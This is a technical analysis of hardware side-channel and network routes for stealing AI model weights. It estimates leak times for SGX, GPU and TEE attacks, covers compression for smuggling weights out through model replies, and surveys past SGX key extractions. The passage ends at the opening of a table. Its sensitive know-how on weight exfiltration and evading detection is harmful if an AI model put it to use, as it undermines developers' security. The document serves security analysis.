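An attacker with physical access can measure a chip's power use or the radio waves it gives off, both of which vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. The attacker tries possible values for a weight, predicts the signal each would produce for many known inputs, and keeps the value that best fits the recordings. Some of this work is still on the scale of individual weights. For example, *Guess My Weight* (2026) presents a method for recovering a single 4-byte weight from power measurements.

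In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the parts of a graphics processor that do most of the computation in modern AI models. They held a probe just above the chip of a small Nvidia computer and extracted all 288 one-byte weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. This typically took between 100,000 and 300,000 recordings. They also had to set some of the inputs to zero so that each result they measured depended on a single unknown weight.

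Horvath and colleagues then placed an antenna a metre from a desktop graphics card, with glass in between, while the card ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights and looked for the eighth in each of three matrices. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first of 5,106 candidates in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the last. They describe this as proof that the signal exists and say that exploiting it is not yet practical.

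They also point out that a thief may not need the whole model. Many companies start from an open model and customise it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Anyone can download the original, so only the adapter is secret.

Leaking only the adapter is much faster than leaking the whole model. In a model with 7 billion weights, 32 layers and attention matrices 4,096 numbers wide, a typical small adapter (rank 8) on the four attention matrices of every layer has about 8.4 million weights. At 2 bytes per weight, the adapter fills about 17 megabytes and the whole model about 14 gigabytes. At the 38 new bytes per second of the language-classifier test, the adapter would take about five days to leak and the whole model more than 11 years. This shortcut does not work against a developer that trained its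 own model from scratch and never published it. Horvath and colleagues accept that an attacker would then have to recover every weight.

Three of the five *Kraken* researchers also worked on a more pessimistic study, published in November 2026. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) write that, to their knowledge, nobody has extracted every layer of a realistic trained model from a device in this way. They simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements, who needed fewer than ten recordings to recover a key for AES, the standard encryption cipher, but could need more than 150,000 to recover the exact weights of a simple network.

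Approximate copies were much easier to make. An eight-layer network took 5,000 recordings and an 11-layer one took 20,000. For the 21-layer ResNet-18, even 200,000 were not enough, and computing for that attempt cost more than $5,000. The number of recordings needed grew exponentially with the number of layers, while the total number of weights seemed to matter little. A network discards information as it processes an input, so the data reaching its deeper layers varies less, and an attacker needs varied data to tell one possible weight from another.

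With realistic noise, the simulated attack failed within the first two layers. From 12.24 million recordings of another trained image network, it got 33.9 percent of the first layer's weights exactly right and 1.74 percent of the second's. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, has 96 layers, and Qaiss and colleagues think their methods are unlikely to work on models of that kind.

### A model a billion times larger

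A model a billion times larger than the language classifier would have 376 billion weights and fill about 1.5 terabytes. If everything else stayed the same, leaking its weights would take roughly 1,270 years instead of 40 seconds.

Most of the other differences between the classifier and a large model would hurt the attacker. The whole classifier fitted in the fastest cache, and the program kept reusing it, so the attacker could sample each byte thousands of times. In a large model, any one weight may be in that cache only briefly each time the model runs. Page swapping could bring an enclave's weights back into the cache as often as needed, but CacheOut's picture test relied on this and gained only about 3 new bytes per second.

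The number of errors would also grow with the model. If 4.8 percent of the weights were wrong, as in the classifier test, the copy would contain about 18 billion wrong weights, which would be harder to detect than a wrong key.

The damage these errors would do is less clear. Rakin and colleagues cite research in which changing a few dozen weights out of millions ruined a network, but attackers can choose the weights that do the most harm. Qaiss and colleagues found that rounding usually removes a tiny error in one weight within a few steps of the calculation. Leaked bytes can be wrong by much more than that, so a copy with billions of random errors might need further training before it was usable.

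A thief could settle for a substitute model by taking only the top bit of each 1-byte weight, as in *DeepSteal*. This would cut the data by a factor of eight and the time from 1,270 years to about 160, which is still far too long. The thief would then have to train the model to fill in the rest. This costs little for a small image classifier and a few thousand pictures, but a frontier model would need large amounts of data and computing power, which are much of what the thief hoped to avoid paying for.

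The tests give no reason to think that side-channel methods get more efficient as models grow, though they don't prove that copying a large model this way is impossible. With a larger model, methods that read stored data have more bytes to read, and methods that work out weights from a network's behaviour also have more layers to work through.

### Secrets much smaller than the weights

A model's large size protects it less when a small secret is enough to unlock the weights. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, studied systems that run only part of a language model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). One design stores the weights in scrambled order on an ordinary graphics processor and keeps the order secret inside the TEE. Before sending data to the graphics processor, the TEE adds random numbers, or noise,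 to hide how it has rearranged the data. It later subtracts the effect of the noise from the result.

Calculating the effect of fresh noise would require the TEE to do the large multiplication itself, which the design is meant to avoid. Practical systems therefore prepare a small, fixed set of noise patterns and mix them in new proportions each time. The mixtures look random, but an attacker who watches enough of them can work out what they have in common, cancel the noise and recover the secret order.

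The attack took about six minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and Saini and colleagues show that it scales to models with 405 billion. It recovers the real weights rather than a substitute. The layer fills about 436 megabytes at 2 bytes per weight, but the attacker had the scrambled weights from the start and lacked only their order. Even the longest list of positions needed to unscramble a layer takes up about 25 kilobytes. Dividing the layer's full size by the attack time gives 1.2 megabytes per second, nearly 700 times the best measured rate from an SGX enclave, but this isn't a leakage rate because most of that data never had to leak. Saini and colleagues assumed a perfect TEE with no side channels, and the attack worked because the system reused secret material.

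In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) recovered users' prompts and the model's replies, rather than its weights, from language models running in a confidential virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. To save time, some serving software skips the weights of neurons that are inactive for the token (word or piece of a word) being processed. The machine's owner can see which memory pages the model uses and infer which neurons are active.

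Jo and colleagues watched 100 neurons in the first layer and got one yes-or-no reading from each per token. They then ran their own copy of the model, tried likely words in turn and kept the first that produced the same pattern. On five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion weights, the recovered text scored above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original and has a maximum of 1 for a perfect match. Watching fewer neurons led to mistakes. With 40 neurons on one model, for example, "19 April 1984" was recovered as "19 April 2001".

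The monitoring slowed the models by only 3.7 to 7.2 percent. For a prompt of 64 tokens, the attacker needs about 800 bytes of observations, roughly half the size of the language classifier that CacheOut copied. The attack also worked when the victim had added a private LoRA adapter, although the researchers then had to watch up to 400 neurons. The attack requires a copy of the base model's weights, which is easy to get if the model is open. Jo and colleagues list keeping the weights private as one possible defence.

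## How large are frontier weights, and how long would they take to leak?

The largest models available for download in late 2026 take up roughly one to five terabytes. ÆPIC Leak, the fastest measured leak of data from an SGX enclave, extracts 1.76 kilobytes per second, so leaking one terabyte would take 18 years. An attacker could cut that time by leaking through many processor cores at once, so the estimate depends on how many cores the attacker could use. It also depends on whether the leak can reach every byte.

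### From parameters to bytes

A model's parameters are the numbers that make up its weights. Its size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits each one takes up, divided by eight:

S = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes (TB, a trillion bytes) at 16 bits each, 1 TB at 8 bits, and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Developers usually train models in 16-bit numbers and often round them to 8 or 4 bits before deploying a model. This rounding, called quantization, lets the model run on fewer chips, usually with little loss of quality.

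Alibaba's Qwen3.8 is available in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit forms. The developer's model card on Hugging Face, *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, gives it 2.4 trillion parameters. A setup guide for vLLM, a program for running language models, lists the weights at 4.45 tebibytes (4.89 TB) in 16-bit form, 2.27 (2.50 TB) in 8-bit form and 1.32 (1.45 TB) in one of the 4-bit forms (vLLM, *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*). The formula predicts 4.8, 2.4 and 1.2 TB. The 4-bit file is a fifth larger than predicted because such formats also store a scaling factor for each small block of weights, and developers tend to leave the most sensitive layers at higher precision.

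Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has more parameters than Qwen3.8 but takes up less space than that model's 8-bit version. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the developer's description on Hugging Face, *Kimi K3*. Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, so the 4-bit file is the original release rather than a lossy compression of it. One user's copy on Hugging Face takes up 1.56 TB.

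For other large models, developers give the number of parameters but no file size. MiniMax announced M4 in December 2026 with 2.74 trillion parameters. Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). At 8 bits per parameter, Large 4 would take up 1 TB, which is convenient for the calculations below.

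Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so any figure is an estimate. Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026) gives a third-hand estimate for Anthropic's Mythos 5 of about 8 trillion parameters, which the *Financial Times* had attributed to people in the industry. If that is right, the weights would fill about 8 TB at 8 bits per parameter and 4 TB at 4 bits.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Size of weights | Basis |
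|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, 16-bit | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.89 TB | Published |
| Qwen3.8, 8-bit | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 2.50 TB | Published |
| Qwen3.8, 4-bit | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 1.45 TB | Published |
| Kimi K3, 4-bit | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.56 TB | A user's copy |
| MiniMax M4 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 2.74 TB | Calculated at 8 bits |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 1.6 TB | Calculated at 8 bits |
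| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | – | 1 TB | Calculated at 8 bits |
| Mythos 5 | about 8 trillion | – | about 8 TB | Industry estimate, calculated at 8 bits |

Models are also getting larger. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek's models grew from 671 billion parameters in late 2024 to 1.6 trillion in April 2026, with 8 trillion planned, and that ByteDance is training a model that may reach 10 trillion. Storing parameters at lower precision offsets some of this growth, but precision can't fall much further. Going from 4 bits per parameter to 2 would at most halve a model's size.

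### Why the unused experts count too

The "used per token" column shows that Qwen3.8 uses 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters for each token, about 4 percent. If those were enough for a thief, leaking them would take about one twenty-fifth as long as leaking the whole model.

Qwen3.8 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 512 small networks called experts. For each token, a component called the router picks 10 of them, in addition to one that every token uses. The router chooses separately in each layer and may pick a different 10 for the next token, so a few pages of varied text will draw on a large share of the experts. A thief who copied only the 95 billion parameters used for one token would lack most of the experts, including ones the next token may need.

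The companies that run these models also have to keep all the experts ready, because any of them may be used for the next token. At 8 bits, 95 billion parameters would fit easily on one of Nvidia's B300 graphics processors, which have 268 gigabytes of memory each, but vLLM lists 16 of them for the 8-bit version of Qwen3.8.

A thief could still leave out some of the experts. The same guide lists a version of Qwen3.8 from which Red Hat's AI team removed the less useful experts, making it 21 percent smaller than the ordinary 4-bit version. Choosing which experts to drop normally requires running the model, which the thief can't do yet. Someone who controls the operating system might instead learn which experts are rarely used by watching which memory pages the model accesses. Saving a fifth of the time would make little difference to a theft that takes decades.

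Splitting a model into experts also makes attacks like ZombieLoad harder, because they catch only the data a core happens to be loading. If the router spreads its choices evenly, any given expert in Qwen3.8 is used for about one token in 51. An attacker who wants the weights of a rarely used expert has to wait until the model uses it, or send text that causes the model to use it.

### The time to copy a terabyte

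The time needed to leak a model is

T = S / (r × k)

where S is the size of the weights in bytes, r is the number of usable bytes per second that leak from one core, and k is the number of cores leaking different parts of the weights at the same time. With one core and ÆPIC Leak's more careful setting, a terabyte takes 10¹² / 334.8 seconds, or about 3 billion seconds. A year has 31.6 million seconds, so this is about 95 years.

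The next table repeats the calculation for four published rates and four sizes, using one core. A trillion parameters take up 0.5 TB at 4 bits each and 1 TB at 8 bits each.

| Rate per core | 0.5 TB | 1 TB | 1.56 TB (Kimi K3) | 8 TB (estimate for Mythos 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.54 B/s (CacheOut, picture in an enclave) | 646 years | 1,290 years | 2,010 years | 10,300 years |
| 334.8 B/s (ÆPIC Leak, careful setting) | 47 years | 95 years | 148 years | 757 years |
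| 1.76 kB/s (ÆPIC Leak, fast setting) | 9 years | 18 years | 28 years | 144 years |
| 5,870 B/s (Downfall, covert channel outside SGX) | 2.7 years | 5.4 years | 8.4 years | 43 years |

Every row underestimates how long a leak would take, because it uses a published rate instead of the usable rate the formula requires. At the roughly 3 new bytes per second that CacheOut actually gained, leaking a terabyte would take more than 10,000 years. The ÆPIC Leak rates include wrong bytes, about 78 billion per terabyte at the careful setting and 160 billion at the fast one. Downfall's rate doesn't come from an enclave.

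For comparison, the vLLM project reports loading the 1.45 TB version of Qwen3.8 from shared storage in 306 seconds. That is about 4.7 billion bytes per second, or roughly 14 million times the careful ÆPIC Leak rate.

The 0.5 TB column applies only if the enclave holds a 4-bit model. A thief cannot leak a 4-bit copy of a model that the server keeps at 8 bits. They can at most read part of each number, and attacks that use cache timing usually recover whole bytes. If each weight takes up two bytes, the thief could read only the more significant byte and halve the work. Each byte of a 4-bit model holds two weights, so there is no obvious half to skip.

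Few models stay in service long enough for their weights to leak completely at these rates. Moonshot's description of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face includes test results from July 2026, and by December MiniMax was comparing its own model with Kimi K3.1. The main problem for the thief is that the leak stops when the operator unloads the weights. A stolen copy of last year's model is also worth less, although it may still be worth having. If the developer updates the model partway through the leak, the thief ends up with parts of two versions, which might not work together.

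To copy 1 TB in six months, one core would need to leak about 63,000 usable bytes per second, 36 times the fastest rate measured on an enclave. At the highest published rate, ZombieLoad's 39.66 kilobytes per second, the copy would take about 292 days, or 146 days for a 4-bit copy, which is short enough to matter. But that rate counts repeated readings of a single value.

A new flaw could still change the result. ÆPIC Leak can read roughly 9 million bytes of leftover data per second, before the attacker picks out the bytes that belong to the enclave. A similar flaw that returned only the requested bytes at that speed would let one core copy a terabyte in about 31 hours. Nobody has published such an attack on SGX. The table covers only attacks that researchers have demonstrated, and no physical limit rules out a faster one.

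### A thousand cores at once

An attacker can speed up the theft with known flaws by leaking from many cores at once. With k = 1,000 cores, the leak that takes 95 years at 334.8 bytes per second would take about 35 days. At the fast ÆPIC Leak setting, it would take less than a week. Models stay in service much longer than either, so the long times in the table don't by themselves rule out bulk theft.

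The largest third-generation Xeon processors, the server generation that ÆPIC Leak affects, have 40 cores, so a server with two of them has 80. If every core could leak at full speed, 13 such servers would provide the thousand cores needed. Thirty-five days on a thousand cores is about 830,000 core-hours. At a typical cloud price of a few cents per core-hour, this would cost tens of thousands of dollars, far less than training a frontier model.

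An ordinary cloud customer could not do this by renting the servers, because ÆPIC Leak requires control of the host operating system. Borrello and colleagues note that hypervisors normally block virtual machines from reaching the faulty registers, which protects cloud customers from one another. The attacker would have to be the data centre's operator, someone who had broken into the operator's administration systems, a government that could compel the operator, or a customer running the model on its own servers under an agreement that the weights stay sealed inside enclaves. SGX is supposed to keep out all of these attackers, and thirteen servers would not be unusual for any of them.

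The weights would also have to be in the enclaves, whereas frontier models normally run in the memory of graphics processors. A developer would have to be serving the model from the main processors, or at least keeping the decrypted weights in their memory, on about 13 servers that still had the flaw. Even the 4-bit Kimi K3 is too big for the terabyte of protected memory in the largest of these servers, so one copy would need two of them.

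Nobody has shown that leakage rates add up across cores. Borrello and colleagues measured theirs on a laptop chip. Each core has its own copy of the buffer they read from, so 80 cores could in principle leak 80 different pages at once. But the cores share the outer cache and the path to memory, and each would be moving enclave pages in and out thousands of times per second. That traffic might slow them all down or add to the unrelated data that the attacker has to sort through. A k of 1,000 could be only a few hundred in practice.

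The formula also assumes that no two cores copy the same part. An attacker who can choose addresses can ensure this by giving each core its own range. But one who collects bytes at random needs about 28 trillion readings to get all one trillion bytes, which takes about 2.7 years instead of 35 days. Getting 95 percent of them takes only 3 trillion readings. The bytes would also arrive in no known order.

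CacheOut lets the attacker choose which data to leak, but it is too slow even with a thousand cores. At 24.54 bytes per second per core, leaking a terabyte would take about 470 days. At 3 new bytes per second per core, it would take more than ten years.

### Bytes that no core can reach

ÆPIC Leak is the only published attack that could make the thousand-core theft fast enough, but it can't read most of the data. It reaches 37.5 percent of each stored page and misses the same parts every time, so running it longer would not recover the other 62.5 percent. At 334.8 bytes per second, a single core would take about 35 years to read everything the attack can reach in a terabyte. The remaining 60 years in the table would add nothing, because that figure comes from dividing the full terabyte by the leakage rate.

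With a thousand cores, the attack would reach this limit after 13 days. The thief would then have 375 gigabytes of the terabyte, about 29 gigabytes of it wrong, and more cores or more time would not help. Every core runs into the same gaps. (A program that kept moving its weights through the processor's registers might give away somewhat more, because the attack can read half of any data copied that way.)

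Someone with three-eighths of a model would have no intact part of the network, because the missing bytes are spread evenly through every layer. At one byte per weight, each neuron would lose roughly five in eight of its connections. The retrained copy in *DeepSteal* relied mainly on having the top bit of most weights, whereas ÆPIC Leak would give all of the bits for some weights and none for the rest. Retraining might still recover something useful, but no one has tried it on a large language model with this pattern of gaps.

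S in the formula should therefore be the number of bytes the attack can reach, and the leak time should be reported with the share of the model those bytes make up. The thousand-core attack, for example, is better described as leaking 37.5 percent of the model in 13 days than as leaking the whole model in 35 days.

### Smaller copies for theft over a network

Research on another kind of theft seems at first to shorten all these times. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied an intruder who has already broken into a server and must smuggle the weights out over its network. They found that such a thief can shrink the weights much further than the companies that run models do. Two of them had reported the main result in a 2024 workshop abstract, Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*

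A thief who compresses a model only needs to rebuild it once and can spend time and computing power on repairs, whereas a company needs to run the compressed model efficiently. Brown and colleagues cut each layer's weights into short groups and build a small table of typical groups. They replace each group with the number of the closest entry, then compress the remaining difference in the same way, between one and four times. After the theft, the thief looks up the entries, rebuilds the approximate weights and trains the model a little more to repair the damage.

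They tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and repaired it with a billion tokens of training, about 0.014 percent of what the original had received. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the rebuilt model scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. A version compressed to the same size with a leading method meant for ordinary use scored 23.5 percent, no better than guessing. A model with random weights also did no better than guessing after the same extra training, so the repaired model's knowledge must have come from the stolen weights.

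Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. At 0.58 bits, or nearly 28-fold compression, the score fell to 48.4.

The results were less impressive for a larger model, Qwen2-7B, which dropped from 70.5 percent to 61.2 percent at 2.26 bits per parameter and to 48.5 percent at about 1.5. It had only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain the difference. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 70B, might survive 160-fold compression, to 0.1 bits per parameter. They base this on how close the compressed weights were to the originals, and did not fully test the resulting model's performance. The claim that larger models compress better is plausible, but it needs a proper test on a large model.

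These ratios are relative to 16-bit weights, so they can't be multiplied by the savings from a 4-bit format. Kimi K3 already uses only about 4.5 bits per parameter, so compressing it to 1.15 bits would make it about four times smaller, from 1.56 TB to roughly 400 GB.

To see what compression does for a thief, Brown and colleagues use a formula much like the one for leaks:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

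M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. The thief opens accounts with the service and hides the weights in the model's ordinary replies. E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. A limit on uploads would restrict E.

Their example is a 1.8-trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter, or 3.6 TB, which a thief extracts through 200,000 fake accounts by hiding data in a tenth of each reply. They assume that a user who gets only text receives 240,000 bits per day, about ten pages. At that rate, the whole model would take 6,000 days to smuggle out, more than 16 years. Compressed 32-fold, the most extreme case they consider, it would take about 188 days. If each user also receives one image per day, the uncompressed model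 would take 118 days and the compressed one less than four days. With half an hour of video per user per day, even the uncompressed model would take under four hours, so the type of output affects the time more than compression does.

The thief's chance of success is (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance that the defender notices the theft on each day and T is the number of days it takes. Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1 percent, which they call highly situational. At that rate, the thief has even odds of going unnoticed for about 690 days. In the text-only example, the chance of success is about 0.25 percent without compression and 83 percent with it.

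The same term can be applied to a side-channel leak. A thief who needs 95 years on one machine would have about one chance in a thousand trillion of going unnoticed. For 35 days on a thousand cores, the formula gives 97 percent, but this misleadingly treats the whole operation as one target with one daily risk. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores the extra attention that more activity might attract. If each of a thousand machines carried its own independent risk of 0.1 percent per day, the chance of going unnoticed would be as small as for one machine over 95 years, because the number of machine-days is the same. With 13 servers, it would be about 64 percent. The thief can therefore lower the risk by using more cores per machine, but not by using more machines. None of this applies if the thief runs the data centre and there is nobody else to notice.

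Compression doesn't speed up the leak, because every byte has to leak at full size before the thief can compress it. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief already has the unencrypted weights, and they leave hardware security out of their analysis. Their compression method has to read the weights to sort them into groups. Someone attacking an enclave can't read the weights until they have leaked, and the encrypted file on disk looks like random data, which doesn't compress. A thief who could make the enclave compress the weights would already control its code and wouldn't need a side channel.

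With one leaking core, compressing the weights after leaking them would also help little. The text-only route in the example carries about 6,900 bytes per second, roughly 20 times what ÆPIC Leak delivers at its careful setting, so most of the route's capacity would go unused.

A thousand cores would leak a terabyte in 35 days, but smuggling it out in text replies would take about four and a half years, almost 50 times as long. Compression would therefore be useful again to an intruder with no other way to get the data out. If a trillion-parameter model still worked after compression to 1.15 bits per parameter, smuggling it out would take about 240 days, still far longer than the leak. An attacker who owns the servers could instead copy the leaked data to a disk.

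## How have keys been taken out of SGX?

A terabyte of weights is 62.5 billion times the size of a 16-byte key, so a side channel that would take centuries to leak a model can leak a key in seconds or minutes. Researchers repeatedly extracted keys from SGX enclaves between 2018 and 2023, using software alone. Four attacks (Foreshadow, SgxPectre, SGAxe and ÆPIC Leak) also extracted a machine's attestation key, the private key used to prove to outsiders that an enclave is genuine.

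In one CacheOut experiment, van Schaik and colleagues needed about a minute and a half to read a 16-byte sealing key out of an enclave. That is less than 0.2 bytes per second, far below the speeds researchers report for bulk reading. At that rate, reading a 32-byte key would take about three minutes, and reading a terabyte would take about 178,000 years.

### Why a slow, noisy leak is enough

A key is short and usually sits in a predictable place. Borrello and colleagues point out that enclave code is rarely secret and that SGX does not randomise an enclave's memory layout. An attacker can therefore run the same program on another computer, note where the key ends up, and target only those bytes.

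An attacker can often find the key without knowing where it is in memory. In a CacheOut test on ordinary encryption software, outside SGX, van Schaik and colleagues sampled a whole page of memory in 76 seconds. They then treated every run of 16 bytes as a possible key, calculated the values the software would have derived from it, and looked for those values in the data that followed. The search took about three minutes.

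The attacker can also read the same bytes thousands of times, because the operating system can pause an enclave while the key is in memory. Each extra reading helps separate the key from the noise.

Finally, an attacker can check whether a guessed key is right. SGX's standard software seals data with AES-GCM, a form of AES encryption that stores an authentication tag with each file, and only the right key produces a matching tag. In the CacheOut experiment, the attackers had an average of 4.5 candidates left for each byte of the key, and 747,000 possible keys in total. They tried these in 5 seconds and found the one that matched. Most bytes must have had only one or two candidates, since 4.5 for every byte would have meant about 28 billion keys and roughly two days of searching.

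This kind of search can also correct errors at ordinary rates. At ÆPIC Leak's careful setting, 7.8 percent of bytes were wrong, so a 16-byte key would contain one or two errors on average. Borrello and colleagues could test 403 million AES keys per second on a desktop processor. At that speed, trying every possible correction of up to three bytes takes about 23 seconds. If errors were independent, this would recover the key about 97 percent of the time. Someone copying weights could not correct errors this way, because they have no tag to check the weights against.

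### Foreshadow and SgxPectre

Van Bulck and colleagues used Foreshadow to extract sealing keys from enclaves Intel wrote. They used one of these keys to decrypt the Quoting Enclave's stored attestation key, which let them pass off an ordinary program as an enclave. They could also decrypt an enclave's sealed data, change it and seal it again, and SGX could not detect the change.

The basic attack let an ordinary program read an enclave's secrets without controlling the operating system, as long as the secrets were already in the processor's fastest cache. Administrator rights made the attack more reliable.

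In *SGXPECTRE Attacks* (2018), Chen, Chen and colleagues took the same kinds of key by misleading the processor's branch predictor, which guesses where a program will jump next. An attacker outside the enclave can train the predictor to guess wrongly. The enclave then briefly runs the wrong instructions, which read a secret and leave a trace of it in the cache. Chen and colleagues found suitable instructions in the standard libraries that most enclaves include, so an enclave could be vulnerable even if its developer's own code had no flaws.

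SgxPectre was slow. On a Core i5-6200U laptop, it took between 414 and 3,677 seconds to read 184 bytes of saved register values, averaging 6.6 seconds per byte. The attack was difficult partly because the leaking instruction read four bytes at once, while the attackers could distinguish only 256 values. They had to know three of the bytes to work out the fourth, so they started beside memory that always holds the same value and moved along one byte at a time.

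At 6.6 seconds per byte, reading a sealing key takes less than two minutes. Chen and colleagues paused Intel's Quoting Enclave while it decrypted its attestation key, read the sealing key from the enclave's working memory, and finished the decryption outside the enclave. As far as they knew, they were the first to take Intel's secrets from an enclave signed by Intel.

### From a sealing key to the attestation key

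The key in the CacheOut experiment was only a test key, held in a copy of the Quoting Enclave that Van Schaik and colleagues had compiled from Intel's published source code. They could not attack the real enclave on their laptop because Intel had denied the machine trusted status and a working attestation key over a flaw in its built-in graphics processor.

For SGAxe, van Schaik and colleagues moved to a desktop computer with a Core i9-9900K processor and a separate graphics card. They installed all of Intel's updates, and Intel's attestation server confirmed that the machine was trusted.

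The attack exploits the way SGX stores the attestation key. An Intel program called the Provisioning Enclave obtains the key when the machine is set up, encrypts it with a sealing key, and gives the encrypted file to the operating system to store. Any enclave signed by Intel can compute the sealing key on that processor, so that the Quoting Enclave can decrypt the file later. An attacker who controls the operating system therefore already has the encrypted attestation key and needs only the 16-byte sealing key to decrypt it.

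The Quoting Enclave computes its 16-byte sealing key whenever a program asks it to sign something. Van Schaik and colleagues asked for a signature, stopped the enclave partway through, and used CacheOut to read the sealing key from its memory. They then used that key to decrypt the file containing the machine's attestation key.

To test it, they built a version of the Quoting Enclave that would sign anything. They gave it a report whose enclave identity field contained the words "This enclave should not be trusted". Intel's server checked the signature and returned "OK".

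### Correcting errors with the key schedule

CacheOut read the sealing key with errors, but AES provided a way to correct them. AES encrypts data in ten rounds and expands a 16-byte key into a separate round key for each. With the original, that makes 11 keys of 16 bytes, or 176 bytes in all. Over five runs, van Schaik and colleagues read an average of 148.6 of these bytes correctly, or 84 percent, but they did not know which 27 or so were wrong. If the errors were independent, any particular 16-byte key would be entirely correct only about one time in 15.

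The rule for expanding the key, called the key schedule, ties these bytes together. If the 176 bytes are divided into 44 words of four bytes each, numbered from w₀ to w₄₃, then from w₄ onwards

wᵢ = wᵢ₋₄ ⊕ wᵢ₋₁

⊕ is the XOR operation, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. For every fourth word, the rule first scrambles wᵢ₋₁ in a fixed way. Any two of the three values in the equation determine the third. For example, if two bytes are 90 and 60, the third must be 102. If the attacker reads 103, at least one of the three readings is wrong.

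Most bytes appear in three such equations, once as the result and twice as an input, so a wrong byte usually breaks all three, while the correct bytes around it are still consistent with one another. Van Schaik and colleagues took the most likely value for each byte of one round key, calculated the next round key, and compared it with the leaked data. They also calculated the third byte in an equation from the other two and discarded candidates that didn't fit. The method came from earlier research on recovering keys from memory chips.

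The attack needed only one complete round key, because the key schedule can be reversed from any round key to recover the original key. The correction took seconds on an ordinary laptop, and the authentication tag on the attestation file confirmed the result.

Model weights have no comparable equations, only a tendency to be small, which makes some values likelier than others.

### Why erasing the key did not help

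Intel's software already erased the sealing key from memory immediately after using it. This would hinder an attacker who could only read memory at random moments. But the key has to be in memory while the enclave uses it, and an SGX attacker decides when the enclave runs.

Van Schaik and colleagues controlled how far the Quoting Enclave ran by removing execute permission from particular pages of its code. When the enclave reached a blocked page, the processor returned control to the operating system. By blocking and unblocking pages in the right order, they let the enclave expand the sealing key, then stopped it for good before it reached the instructions that erase the key.

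This was easier because Intel had recently changed enclaves so that functions returned through a shared routine, to protect against another attack called Load Value Injection. Blocking that routine at the right moment stopped the enclave just after it had expanded the key.

The attackers could then take as long as they wanted, using page swapping to bring the key back into the cache as often as they needed. Defences written into the enclave could not respond because none of its code was running. Van Schaik and colleagues concluded that only a change to the processor could stop the leak.

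### Keys from partial and unsorted leaks

ÆPIC Leak can never read 62.5 percent of a stored page, so it cannot copy the weights in full. It can still extract a key. Borrello and colleagues estimated that a key stored in memory had a 50 percent chance of being in a part of the page the attack could read. If it was not, they could interrupt the enclave once the key was in a register and read the saved copy of the register.

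The saved copy revealed 12 of the key's 16 bytes. Borrello and colleagues could get the other four by interrupting the enclave at a second point. They could also have found those four by trying all of the about 4.3 billion possible values, which their desktop processor could do in 10.7 seconds.

In a test with 100 random AES keys, the attack took 1.35 seconds on average and succeeded 94 times. In the six failures, it had picked up data from other programs. An attacker can usually restart the enclave and try again, so a second attempt would raise the success rate above 99 percent if failures were independent.

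Keys for RSA, an algorithm that uses a public and a private key, took longer. The researchers attacked 1,024-bit RSA, in which the private key depends on two secret prime numbers of 64 bytes each. The attack took 81.81 seconds on average and succeeded in 72 of 100 attempts. It failed 18 times because the researchers did not stop the enclave at the right instruction, and 10 times because they read another program's data. A prime is four times as long as an AES key, but the attack took 60 times as long as the one on AES. The prime passes through a register in pieces, and the researchers had to stop the enclave for each piece.

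Borrello and colleagues needed only one of four secret values in the private key to calculate the rest. They also attacked Intel's official Quoting Enclave and extracted its sealing key, which they used to decrypt the machine's attestation key.

An attacker doesn't always need to choose which address to read, either. Moghimi used Downfall to steal AES keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, running in another virtual machine on the same core. The attacker's virtual machine spent five seconds collecting whatever leaked for each half of a round key. This test did not involve an enclave or control of the operating system.

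Moghimi could pick out the key because OpenSSL loaded the same round keys for every block, while the random data it was encrypting kept changing. He discarded any eight-byte value that appeared fewer than 16 times and combined the rest into possible keys. This left an average of about 170 candidates for a 16-byte key and about 65,000 for a 32-byte key. He tested 100 different keys of each length and recovered all of the 16-byte keys and 86 percent of the 32-byte keys on the first ten-second attempt.

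Moghimi's separate attack on an SGX sealing key took 40 seconds and did require control of the operating system. It worked with hyperthreading off and all of Intel's updates installed, the most secure configuration available for that processor.

### What each attack required

The table lists the conditions for each attack. In every attack, the attacker's program shared a physical core with the victim, either by running at the same time or by taking turns with it.

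| Attack and key | Time and success | Control of the operating system | Other conditions | Intel's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow: sealing and attestation keys | Not given in the 2019 article | Helpful but not required | Key in the fastest cache | Microcode and new SGX keys from 2018 |
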